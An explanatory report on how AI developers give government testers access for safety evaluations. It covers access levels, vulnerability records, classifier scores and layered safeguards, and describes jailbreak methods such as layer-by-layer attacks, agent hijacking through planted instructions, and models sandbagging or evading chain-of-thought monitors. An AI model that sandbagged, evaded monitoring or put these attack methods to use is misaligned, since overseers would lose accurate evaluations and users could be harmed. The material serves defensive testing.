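*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classification in which all the versions described so far can be tested with black-box access. A tester who has a helpful-only model, turns off its classifiers and reads its chain of thought is still sending text and reading the text that comes back. The labels are not standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts helpful-only models in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code and company documents. A developer's statement that it gives "black-box access" could therefore refer to anything from an ordinary customer account to a model without safeguards.

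Grey-box access would let testers see log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word is at every point in an answer. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a million requests from the public would produce it about 100 times. With log-probabilities, a tester who already has the text of the answer can calculate how likely the model is to produce it without waiting for it to appear.

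Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. Testers could use it to remove leftover refusals, or to check whether a model that does poorly on a task would do well after some training on it. Someone who stole the model could do the same, so testing a fine-tuned model gives a better estimate of the worst case than testing a helpful-only model without fine-tuning.

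The deepest access lets testers see a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train simple detectors, called probes, to recognise patterns in these numbers. Anthropic's newest classifier system uses a probe to check Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations in every conversation and pass suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Testers who could see the activations could study what the probe responds to, while black-box testers can only observe whether the system blocks them.

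Gradients show how small changes to the numbers inside a model would alter its output. A computer can use them to find which changes weaken a refusal, so testers don't have to try one wording after another. White-box access gives testers full use of gradients and activations, so they can alter activations as well as read them. Charnock and colleagues argue that such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that testers would miss entirely if they only questioned the model.

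These techniques could also expose more of a developer's secrets. An outsider may be able to use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. Activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Others could learn from fine-tuning records how to remove the model's protections. Developers can reduce these risks by letting testers run approved operations on the company's own servers, so the model's files never leave those servers.

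No developer is publicly known to have given a government fine-tuning access, log-probabilities, activations or gradients. In the nearest documented case, Anthropic shared classifier scores with government testers, which Charnock and colleagues would class as limited grey-box access. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published fairly detailed accounts of what they had provided, which mention none of these deeper forms of access.

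The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern when it asked companies for the highest level of access that any outside tester had received before a release. OpenAI and Meta chose a helpful-only or similar model, and Google DeepMind chose a model with its safety filters disabled. None of the three chose fine-tuning or direct access to activations or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic left the answer blank. Only OpenAI's answer clearly covers government testers, because Google DeepMind and Meta named only private organisations. Developers may also have given deeper access that they have not disclosed, particularly for classified work.

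The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more ambitious. Its examples of adequate access for independent evaluators include activations, gradients and the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Many government tests would not need this much access. A helpful-only model with good tools can probably show whether a novice would get useful help with a virus. Access to activations and gradients matters more when testers worry that a model's behavior in tests is misleading.

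### Changed checkpoints and models that recognise tests

Developers differ in how closely the tested checkpoint matches the released model. xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 so they could test its refusals, but most results in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) are for the final version. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that its published summary did not mention them. Anthropic and Meta said they released the same version that went through their final tests.

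Small late changes are unlikely to teach a model virology, but they could more easily alter how readily it refuses requests. Safeguard results therefore probably go out of date faster than capability results. Charnock and colleagues note that longer testing makes the problem worse in one respect, because it gives the developer more time to change the model before testing ends.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the most important tests on the launch candidate, as OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.5 allowed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic instead took summaries of outside organisations' early findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tried to reproduce them on both the snapshots and the final version. This saves time, but it means that the developer does the final check itself.

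A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might refuse more carefully than it would with a real user, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Or it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model that could complete 80% of the dangerous tasks chose to complete only 3%, testers would wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill. Testing a helpful-only model doesn't remove this risk, because a model that never refuses can still give a poor answer on purpose.

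Testers look for such behaviour by changing the test and by reading the model's reasoning. In its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI varied important features of the test environment to see how they affected the results. It ran Claude Opus 4.7 with and without reasoning, and could read the full chain of thought. Anthropic compared versions of Claude Opus 4.6 by having another Claude model search 1,000 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes, or signs that the model had considered either. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes this description and doubts that future models will keep revealing such intentions in their visible reasoning.

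OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra support that doubt. OpenAI reports that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform and avoid detection, it could do so without detection by chain-of-thought monitors. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. These results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that don't rely only on the chain of thought. For government testers, the most promising ones would require fine-tuning or access to activations.

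## Documents on safeguards and known vulnerabilities

Developers can give government testers internal documents that help them decide where to attack a model, which an ordinary attacker has to work out by trial and error. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given CAISI and UK AISI documented vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, content policies and details of its safeguard architecture. OpenAI reported giving UK AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse and details of how its safeguards were designed.

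### Architecture documents and safeguards reports

An architecture document describes which safeguards exist, the order in which they run and what text each one processes. For example, an input classifier might check only the latest message, while the output classifier checks the whole conversation. A tester who knows this will concentrate on requests whose harmful meaning depends on earlier messages, because only the output classifier could detect them.

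When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies the user, but a tester who sends thousands of automated requests has to record every switch to avoid mistaking Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

These descriptions can go out of date within days. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later it revised the description of one safeguard, which limits help with building frontier AI models, because it had changed what the safeguard did. Testers can partly address this problem by talking with the developer's engineers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions before and during testing, covering both existing and planned safeguards.

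A safeguards report is the developer's argument that its protections are good enough. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends building the argument in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting an account at all and those that keep the protections effective over time.
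3. Gather evidence that they work, partly from third parties.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Testers look for a weak step in a safeguards report's reasoning and attack the system there. If a report concludes that a classifier is adequate because 500 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak, they will ask who did the red-teaming. If generalists did it, their failure is poor evidence that an attacker with a doctorate in virology would also fail, so the testers might assign their own virologist to the problem.

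Few people see these reports in full. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, under which the public and employees with regular clearance received summaries without sensitive details. A government tester with the complete report would therefore know more about the safeguards than many of the company's employees.

### A vulnerability record in use

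A record of a known vulnerability is usually short. This one is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | V-27 |
| Affected component | Input classifier for cybersecurity |
| Type of weakness | Scores each message separately and misses harmful requests that a user builds up over several messages |
| Severity | High |
| Found | 3 March, by the developer's own red team |
| Fix | The classifier now reads the whole conversation |
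| Date of fix | 17 March |

Government testers receive the record in April, along with a new checkpoint and an updated classifier. They first repeat the original attack, because a fix that worked in March may no longer work. For instance, the developer might have accidentally undone the fix while retraining the classifier to block fewer harmless requests. OpenAI ran regression tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra to check that it resisted jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

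The testers also want to know how often the fix works, because "fixed" can mean that one attempt in a hundred still succeeds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one attack technique in over 99% of cases, and the company judged that the few remaining answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic intends to refine it, which gives testers a reason to rerun the old attack after each change.

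The testers then look for related weaknesses. V-27 arose because the classifier received less text than the model did, so they check whether the model can read anything else that the classifier can't. Suppose they find that the classifier can't read attached files, and they report this as V-41, linked to V-27. The developer could patch V-41 alone, but the two records together suggest a better repair: making sure the classifier always receives everything the model receives. Anthropic made a similar structural change in 2025, when it rebuilt part of its safeguards after a government finding instead of blocking the single exploit.

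The third use of the records is to save time. If V-31 is still open and the developer plans to fix it in May, the testers needn't spend a week discovering it again. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends sharing known vulnerabilities to "avoid redundant effort". The testers should still count V-31 when they judge how safe the product is, because an attacker could find it before May.

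The severity entry is the hardest to fill in consistently, as the industry has no agreed scale. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
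- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops and the level is 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity rating therefore needs a date, and testers who inherit an old record should rescore it before relying on it. Ratings can also rise, since a weakness that looked minor on one model may matter more on a stronger one.

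### Why testers need the content policy

Testers learn from content policies which answers the developer means to block. Anthropic gave the two institutes lists of specific prohibited requests together with the criteria for grading answers. Without such a policy, a tester who gets a model to discuss software flaws cannot tell whether a safeguard has failed or the developer allows the answer. The tester may report dozens of failures that the developer will dismiss, or overlook a real one because the answer seemed harmless.

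Anthropic has since published a fairly detailed policy for the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
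| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

If a tester persuades Fable 5 to find a flaw in a piece of software, the tester has to give the same software to other widely available models to determine whether the safeguards have failed under this policy. If those models also find the flaw, the answer belongs to the low-risk category, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin" because Anthropic blocks many of these requests only to be sure of catching worse ones. If no other model finds it, the classifier has let through something it was built to stop.

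A dispute over this boundary took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed its export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic replied that the technique had only made the model do routine defensive work inside the safety margin. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

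Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the jailbreak did little damage, but weaker evidence that the safeguards worked as intended. The policy published in July classifies writing exploits as high-risk, and its exception for what other models can do applies only to finding flaws. The exploit code therefore looks like a failure under the letter of that policy, though it would score 0 for severity because it gave attackers nothing new. Officials and the company could have agreed on both points and still disagreed about whether to withdraw the model. With a shared policy and severity scale, they could at least have found out sooner where they disagreed.

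The policy can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. An answer that is acceptable on one account might therefore be a failure on another, so testers have to know how the developer has classified their own.

A content policy records the developer's choices, which may be wrong. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, it used the definition of misuse in OpenAI's own policies. A government expert with access to classified information might recognise that an answer the policy allows would remove a real obstacle for a weapons programme. Testers should report such answers separately from safeguard failures, because fixing them requires changing the policy, and a better classifier would only enforce the old policy more accurately.

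### How much the developers disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure about safeguards, which they call safety mitigations. The last column of the table shows each level applied to an invented classifier.

| Level | What testers receive | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of the safeguards, the types of incident the developer tracks, and known vulnerabilities | "We use an input classifier for biology. It has had trouble with disguised text." |
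| Substantial | The design of the filters, monitors and refusal logic, with performance figures and thresholds | "It blocks requests that score above 0.7. It catches 98% of harmful requests about viruses and 85% of those about toxins." |
| Comprehensive | Direct access to the classifiers, the data used to train refusals (including attack prompts), and internal protections such as rules on employee access | Testers run the classifier on its own and read its training examples |

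Each level would change how the testers spend their time. With the minimal description, they might try disguising their requests. The substantial description also shows that 15 in 100 requests about toxins get through, compared with 2 in 100 about viruses, so the testers would probably start with toxins. At the comprehensive level, they could find out why more toxin requests get through, perhaps by noticing that the training examples hardly mention toxins.

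The paper is not entirely consistent about where the levels divide, placing filter thresholds at the substantial level in one passage and at the comprehensive level in another. It also combines disclosure with model access and testing time into three overall access levels. The lowest nominally comes with "minimal information", yet it includes the design and performance figures of the filters. This is because the EU's Code of Practice expects outside evaluators to assess how well safeguards work, which they could not do from a bare list of safeguards.

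Charnock and colleagues cite both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures as examples of the substantial level. That level seems right for Anthropic, which shared its architecture and documented vulnerabilities. Its safeguards reports may count as comprehensive disclosure, because the paper places analyses of how well safeguards work at that level, under a separate heading, internal evaluations. Anthropic does not mention sharing thresholds or the training data for its classifiers.

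OpenAI's place on the scale is less certain. It reported sharing details of safeguard design, which fits the substantial level, but did not mention vulnerability records or performance figures. It may have shared more than it reported. The paper puts the two companies' disclosures in a single list, which makes them look more alike than they do in the companies' own accounts.

Some of this information is also public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the main safeguards: safety training, classifiers that read the activations of two of the three models, scans that block unsafe output in some conversations, and systems that look for patterns across conversations. It reports over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. It also includes scores for the models' answers to difficult prompts without the surrounding safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, avoided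 disallowed answers about violent crime 93.4% of the time.

The card goes beyond a minimal list in places, but its introduction gives no thresholds for the classifiers. Publishing them would help attackers as much as researchers. So would publishing an unfixed vulnerability, which a developer can describe to a tester in confidence months before it can safely tell the public. OpenAI describes its general procedure, which is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. A government tester with the individual records could check whether the company followed it in a particular case.

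### The case against relying on the documents

Anthropic argues that disclosure let testers aim at the most valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". This argument is persuasive when time is short. OpenAI likewise says that UK AISI used knowledge of the system's design to create attacks. One objection to disclosure is that documents can leak, but the more interesting objections concern the testing itself.

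Documents may steer testers toward problems the developer already knows about. For example, an architecture diagram showing every message passing through moderation would have steered UK AISI away from the faulty settings it found in OpenAI's product. A developer's vulnerability list has a similar bias, because a company that worries mostly about disguised text will search for disguises and record what it finds. Testers who then look for variations on the listed weaknesses will find more problems of the same kind.

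The lists may also be incomplete because outsiders have trouble contributing to them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which should help for that model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government collect new jailbreak incidents centrally and assess their severity. If it did, CAISI could compare a developer's list with reports from elsewhere, including jailbreaks of other companies' models that might also work on the developer's.

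Even a complete document may describe the running system incorrectly. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documentation describes intended designs and gives limited insight into how they perform under stress. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes providers that substitute weaker models when their servers are overloaded, without notifying the evaluators. A tester could therefore be attacking a different system from the one documented.

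Testers can check some claims by experiment. If a developer claims that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests, a tester who sends 300 should see about three get through. If the claim is accurate for those requests, the chance of 12 or more getting through is below one in 10,000. A tester who sees 12 get through may have chosen harder requests than the developer did, but in that case the 99% figure is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform against a determined attacker. Claims about the past are harder to test. An outsider cannot easily establish that a list of vulnerabilities is complete, or that the developer made a fix on the recorded date.

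These objections are reasons to check the documents' claims, but weak reasons to withhold them. Testers without the documents also have blind spots, and would waste time on weaknesses that the developer could have described in a sentence.

### Testing first without the documents

One remedy is to test in two stages. Testers first attack the system without the vulnerability records or architecture documents, then receive them and continue. The documents come second because testers who have read them can no longer attack the system without that knowledge.

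The first stage would show how hard the system is for an outsider to break. Informed testing measures this poorly because, as OpenAI points out, some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder to find for attackers without its access and expertise. The first stage would also test how complete the developer's list of vulnerabilities is. Suppose the list contains 20 open vulnerabilities, and testers who haven't seen it find 10, of which 5 are on the list. This suggests that the list covers about half of the vulnerabilities that exist, or 20 out of 40. The developer and testers together know of 25, so about 15 would remain undiscovered. If 9 of the 10 had been on the list, the estimated total would be about 22, with only one left to find.

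Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. In practice both sides tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap, so the number of undiscovered weaknesses is probably higher than the estimate. The comparison must also leave out weaknesses the developer has already fixed, since the testers could no longer find them.

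Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes testing in this order in its account of working with the two institutes. Anthropic came closest by combining government testing with public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It found that the bounties produced many varied reports, while specialist teams found subtler attacks. Comparing the two sets of findings would give some of the benefit of a first stage without documents, although the participants differ in skill as well as in what they know.

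Time is the main obstacle to a proper first stage of testing without documents, since a week would use up a quarter of a four-week test. A second team could work without the documents in parallel, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that people with both the testing skills and the subject knowledge are scarce, and CAISI has few staff to spare. A first stage of two or three days, on the most dangerous subject only, might be a reasonable compromise. The testers would still need the content policy from the first day, because without it they could not tell which attacks had worked.

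## Live safety readings and special test settings

During a test, developers can let testers see how safety systems react to each attempt and can switch off protections that would interrupt the work. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI direct access to classifier scores. OpenAI let UK AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, turned off selected safeguards and suspended account bans, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI confirmed that non-public tools and safeguard details helped its evaluations of both companies' systems.

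### Classifier scores and monitor reasoning

A tester who can see the classifier's score learns how close a blocked request came to getting through, while a customer learns only that it was blocked. Suppose a classifier blocks anything above 0.70, and three wordings of a request score 0.99, 0.96 and 0.73. The tester can see that the last wording nearly worked and concentrate on variations of it. Anthropic says the scores let testers refine their attacks and explore in a more targeted way.

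Scores also help the developer choose a fix when an attack succeeds. If a harmful request gets through with a score of 0.68, the developer could stop it by lowering the threshold slightly. If it gets through with a score of 0.03, the classifier has rated it as harmless, and a threshold low enough to catch it would block a lot of ordinary traffic. The developer then has to retrain the classifier or change the text it receives.

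OpenAI's monitor provides more of an explanation than a score does, because part of it is a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it does, a "safety reasoner" identifies which threat category, if any, the response falls into and blocks high-risk responses. UK AISI could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, see the classifiers' labels in real time and consult the exact wording of the policy.

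With that access, testers can often tell why a harmful answer got through. If the safety reasoner produced no output, the fast classifier probably never passed the conversation on. If its reasoning treated the user as a student revising for an exam, the disguise worked. If it identified the request correctly but found no rule against it, the policy has a gap. An outsider would see the same harmful answer in all three cases, but OpenAI would have to fix a different part of the system in each. The written reasoning may not be what caused the verdict, so testers should still change the request and check whether the verdict changes as expected.

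Scores are more helpful than labels for measuring small improvements, because any rewording of a request can change its score, even if the request doesn't cross the boundary that would change a label such as "high risk."

### Switching off blocks and bans

Normally, a request stops at the first safety layer that blocks it, so testers learn nothing about the later layers. If the developer turns off blocking, the request can continue, and testers can see whether each later layer would have blocked it.

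OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows another use for this setting. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best universal jailbreak OpenAI found, and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly impaired the model. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further protections. Without the 83.0% figure, OpenAI could not have told whether the low success rate came from strong safeguards or from a jailbreak that impaired the model.

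*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a paper with several UK AISI co-authors, recommends testing account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results become more erratic. In its hypothetical test, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers whenever it would have banned them, and adds time to their score as a penalty. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. Experts can estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to try.

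For example, a tester might find a universal jailbreak in 60 hours, during which the developer would have banned eight accounts. If the other team needs 15 hours on average to replace a banned account, the adjusted time is 60 + 8 × 15 = 180 hours. Reporting only the 60 hours would understate the time needed to break the system by a factor of three.

### Testing one layer at a time

Testers can also save a great deal of effort by attacking each layer separately. If a system has three layers that miss 10%, 5% and 2% of attacks, and their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 attempts.

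If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want a 95% chance of at least one success need to reduce this to 5%, which takes about 3/p attempts when p is small.

| What the testers attack | Miss rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A alone | 10% | 30 |
| Layer B alone | 5% | 60 |
| Layer C alone | 2% | 150 |
| Each layer in turn | | 240 |
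| All three layers together | 0.01% | 30,000 |

At one attempt a minute, attacking the three layers one at a time takes four hours, while attacking all three together takes 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks for one person. Automation would shorten both, but the difference would still matter to a small team with a month of access.

The 240 attempts give the testers a weakness in every layer but not a complete attack, because a request that beats layer A may not beat layer C. The testers can then try to exploit all the weaknesses in a single request.

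Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that every layer examines every request. In OpenAI's two-stage monitor, the safety reasoner sees only the conversations that the fast classifier passes on, so the monitor misses an attack if either stage does. If the fast classifier missed 5% of attacks and the safety reasoner missed 10% of those it received, the monitor would miss 14.5%. Multiplying the two rates would wrongly give 0.5%.

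### When layers share a blind spot

The estimate of one failure in 10,000 can be far too low if the layers tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose 1% of attacks use a disguise that none of the three layers can recognise. Separate tests could still show the layers missing 10%, 5% and 2% of attacks, because each figure would include that 1%. But the whole system would fail on about 1% of attacks, 100 times the estimate.

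End-to-end tests can detect an error this large with fairly few attempts. If the system fails 1% of the time, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it stops all 300, testers can be reasonably confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such attacks, though they cannot confirm the figure of one in 10,000. Adding the 240 attempts on single layers brings the total to 540, a small fraction of 30,000.

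Testers can measure the overlap more directly with live readings. If they turn blocking off and record every layer's verdict on the same 300 attacks, layer C should miss about six. Together, A and B would almost certainly stop all six if the layers were independent, but about three would get past every layer if the layers shared the blind spot.

Experiments suggest that this kind of overlap is common among similar safeguards. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. On Yang's measure, the pair is worth about 1.3 independent layers.

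Pairing an AI judge with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than the judge did, but the two together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the system. Yang added rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing new when three judges were also in place. However, the experiment didn't test attacks adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

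Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that examine the same request. If the layers miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Independence means ρ is zero, so only the first term remains. For the two judges in Yang's experiment, ρ is about 0.43, and the second term accounts for almost four-fifths of their joint misses.

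Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked seven safeguards around small open models, one at a time and together. Wherever they had enough data to tell, the failure rate estimated from single layers was lower than that of the assembled system. A single layer's failure rate also depended heavily on the attack. With one safety classifier in place, 3% of attacks succeeded under one automated method and 19% under another. The models date from 2023, so the percentages probably don't carry over to commercial systems, but the dependence on the attack is a good reason not to treat a layer's miss rate as fixed.

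OpenAI tries to reduce overlap in its biological safeguards by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers. The monitor's checks on prompts and responses still seem to overlap considerably, which is not very surprising, since one system does both. On a difficult set of cybersecurity examples, the GPT-5.6 monitor caught 74.9% at the prompt, 79.8% at the response and 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts conversations caught at either point, checking the prompt added less than one percentage point to checking the response, whereas two independent checks would have caught about 95% overall. The corresponding figures in biology were 87.7%, 89.7% and 94.8%, compared with about 99% overall for independent checks.

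End-to-end tests also reveal faults outside the individual layers, such as the settings that let harmful content bypass moderation in OpenAI's product. OpenAI called UK AISI's end-to-end testing "especially beneficial".

### Whether the findings overstate the danger

Attacks found with this help may overstate the danger from real attackers, who don't have it. OpenAI points out that outsiders cannot read the monitor's reasoning, see non-public details of the safeguards or have the ban system switched off, so they would have had more trouble finding some of the same failures. It makes a similar point about its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which access to the model's chain of thought and internal safeguard policies made jailbreaks easier to find.

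OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, finding a universal attack on the full moderation system late in the 2025 campaign took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. UK AISI also thought that usage monitoring would probably have detected anyone developing such an attack on an ordinary account, and that OpenAI would eventually have banned them.

The objection is therefore right about how long an attack takes to find. According to OpenAI, UK AISI often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. An outsider without the live safety readings would presumably have needed longer, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer.

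The objection is a much weaker reason to ignore the attack itself. Testers can repeat a finished attack on an ordinary account with every protection on, and if it works there, other users could run it too. Most of the flags also come from the search for a working jailbreak. Somebody who copies a finished one from a forum doesn't need classifier scores and may set off few flags before getting an answer. Bans are therefore better at stopping people from developing a jailbreak than from reusing one.

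Privileged access also makes a failed search for jailbreaks stronger evidence that the safeguards work. Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra with feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

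Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn the testers' effort into an estimate of real risk. The developer compares the time an attacker would need to get past the safeguards with the time the model would save, then uses expert judgement about how long novices are willing to spend on such a project. In the earlier example, the adjusted time was 180 hours. If the model would save a novice 100 hours, finding a jailbreak would take more time than it saved, but if it would save 1,000 hours, the safeguards would be a modest obstacle. A developer could also correct for the testers' access to classifier scores by timing a second team that works without them.

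Such an estimate can become obsolete overnight, because once someone publishes the jailbreak, the 180 hours falls to almost nothing for everyone else. The developer in the paper's example therefore keeps testing after release and watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat leading companies' classifiers without privileged readings. The objection is therefore much weaker for classifier scores, since a skilled enough team can evidently do without them. It remains strong for bans, because UK AISI ran the attack on accounts exempt from them and expects that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. The institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Developers who suspend bans to speed up testing should therefore also test the bans,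 including whether they would work against someone who spread the attack over many accounts.

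## What joint testing has found and fixed

Government testers have found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies say they have fixed most of those they have disclosed. The companies published the two fullest accounts, which cover 2025, on 12 September of that year. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and a short statement from the AI Security Institute confirm the work but refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Public findings on 2026 models are briefer and less reassuring, especially about hacking.

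### OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and carried on through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team combined knowledge of biosecurity with skill in attacking AI systems, and it was looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI provided helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes, policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. The two sides met about once a week and worked in rounds:

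1. UK AISI attacked a prototype and reported what had worked.
2. OpenAI triaged the report, which normally means reproducing the attack, judging how serious it is and finding the faulty component.
3. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.
4. UK AISI attacked the new version.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, roughly one a week. OpenAI says some led to engineering changes in the product, others to corrections in how the system enforced OpenAI's policies, and others to extra training for the classifiers. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to fix the settings that let harmful content bypass moderation, because more training would not have helped the classifiers catch messages they never received.

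UK AISI also found a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, some by hand and some using automated attacks. OpenAI used the set both to improve the monitor and to measure the improvement. However, a monitor can get better at detecting these attacks without getting better at detecting others, so the fourth step needs people who will try new attacks.

A better measure of progress is the time testers need to find the next jailbreak. Suppose the first takes them 5 hours, and OpenAI fixes it. If the second also takes 5 hours, the fix has removed one attack and left others that are just as easy to find. If the second takes 40 hours, the fix has probably stopped a whole family of attacks.

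OpenAI published no such times for the 2025 work, but it reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. The improvement was probably real, but UK AISI may not be responsible for all of it, because other testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours of work in three campaigns.

### ChatGPT Agent

CAISI looked at a different danger, that an attacker could take over someone else's AI agent. ChatGPT Agent may be logged in to the user's accounts on other websites while it operates a computer. In July 2025, a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents attacked the released product, having already studied the system through early access.

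The team found two new traditional vulnerabilities in the software around the model. At first CAISI thought they were useless to attackers because other protections in the product would block an attack. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The combined attack got past the protections.

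CAISI now had a full exploit chain, a series of weaknesses that an attacker uses one after another. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

In the right circumstances, the attack chain worked about half the time, which is enough for an attacker who can target many users or try repeatedly. Five independent attempts on one user would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

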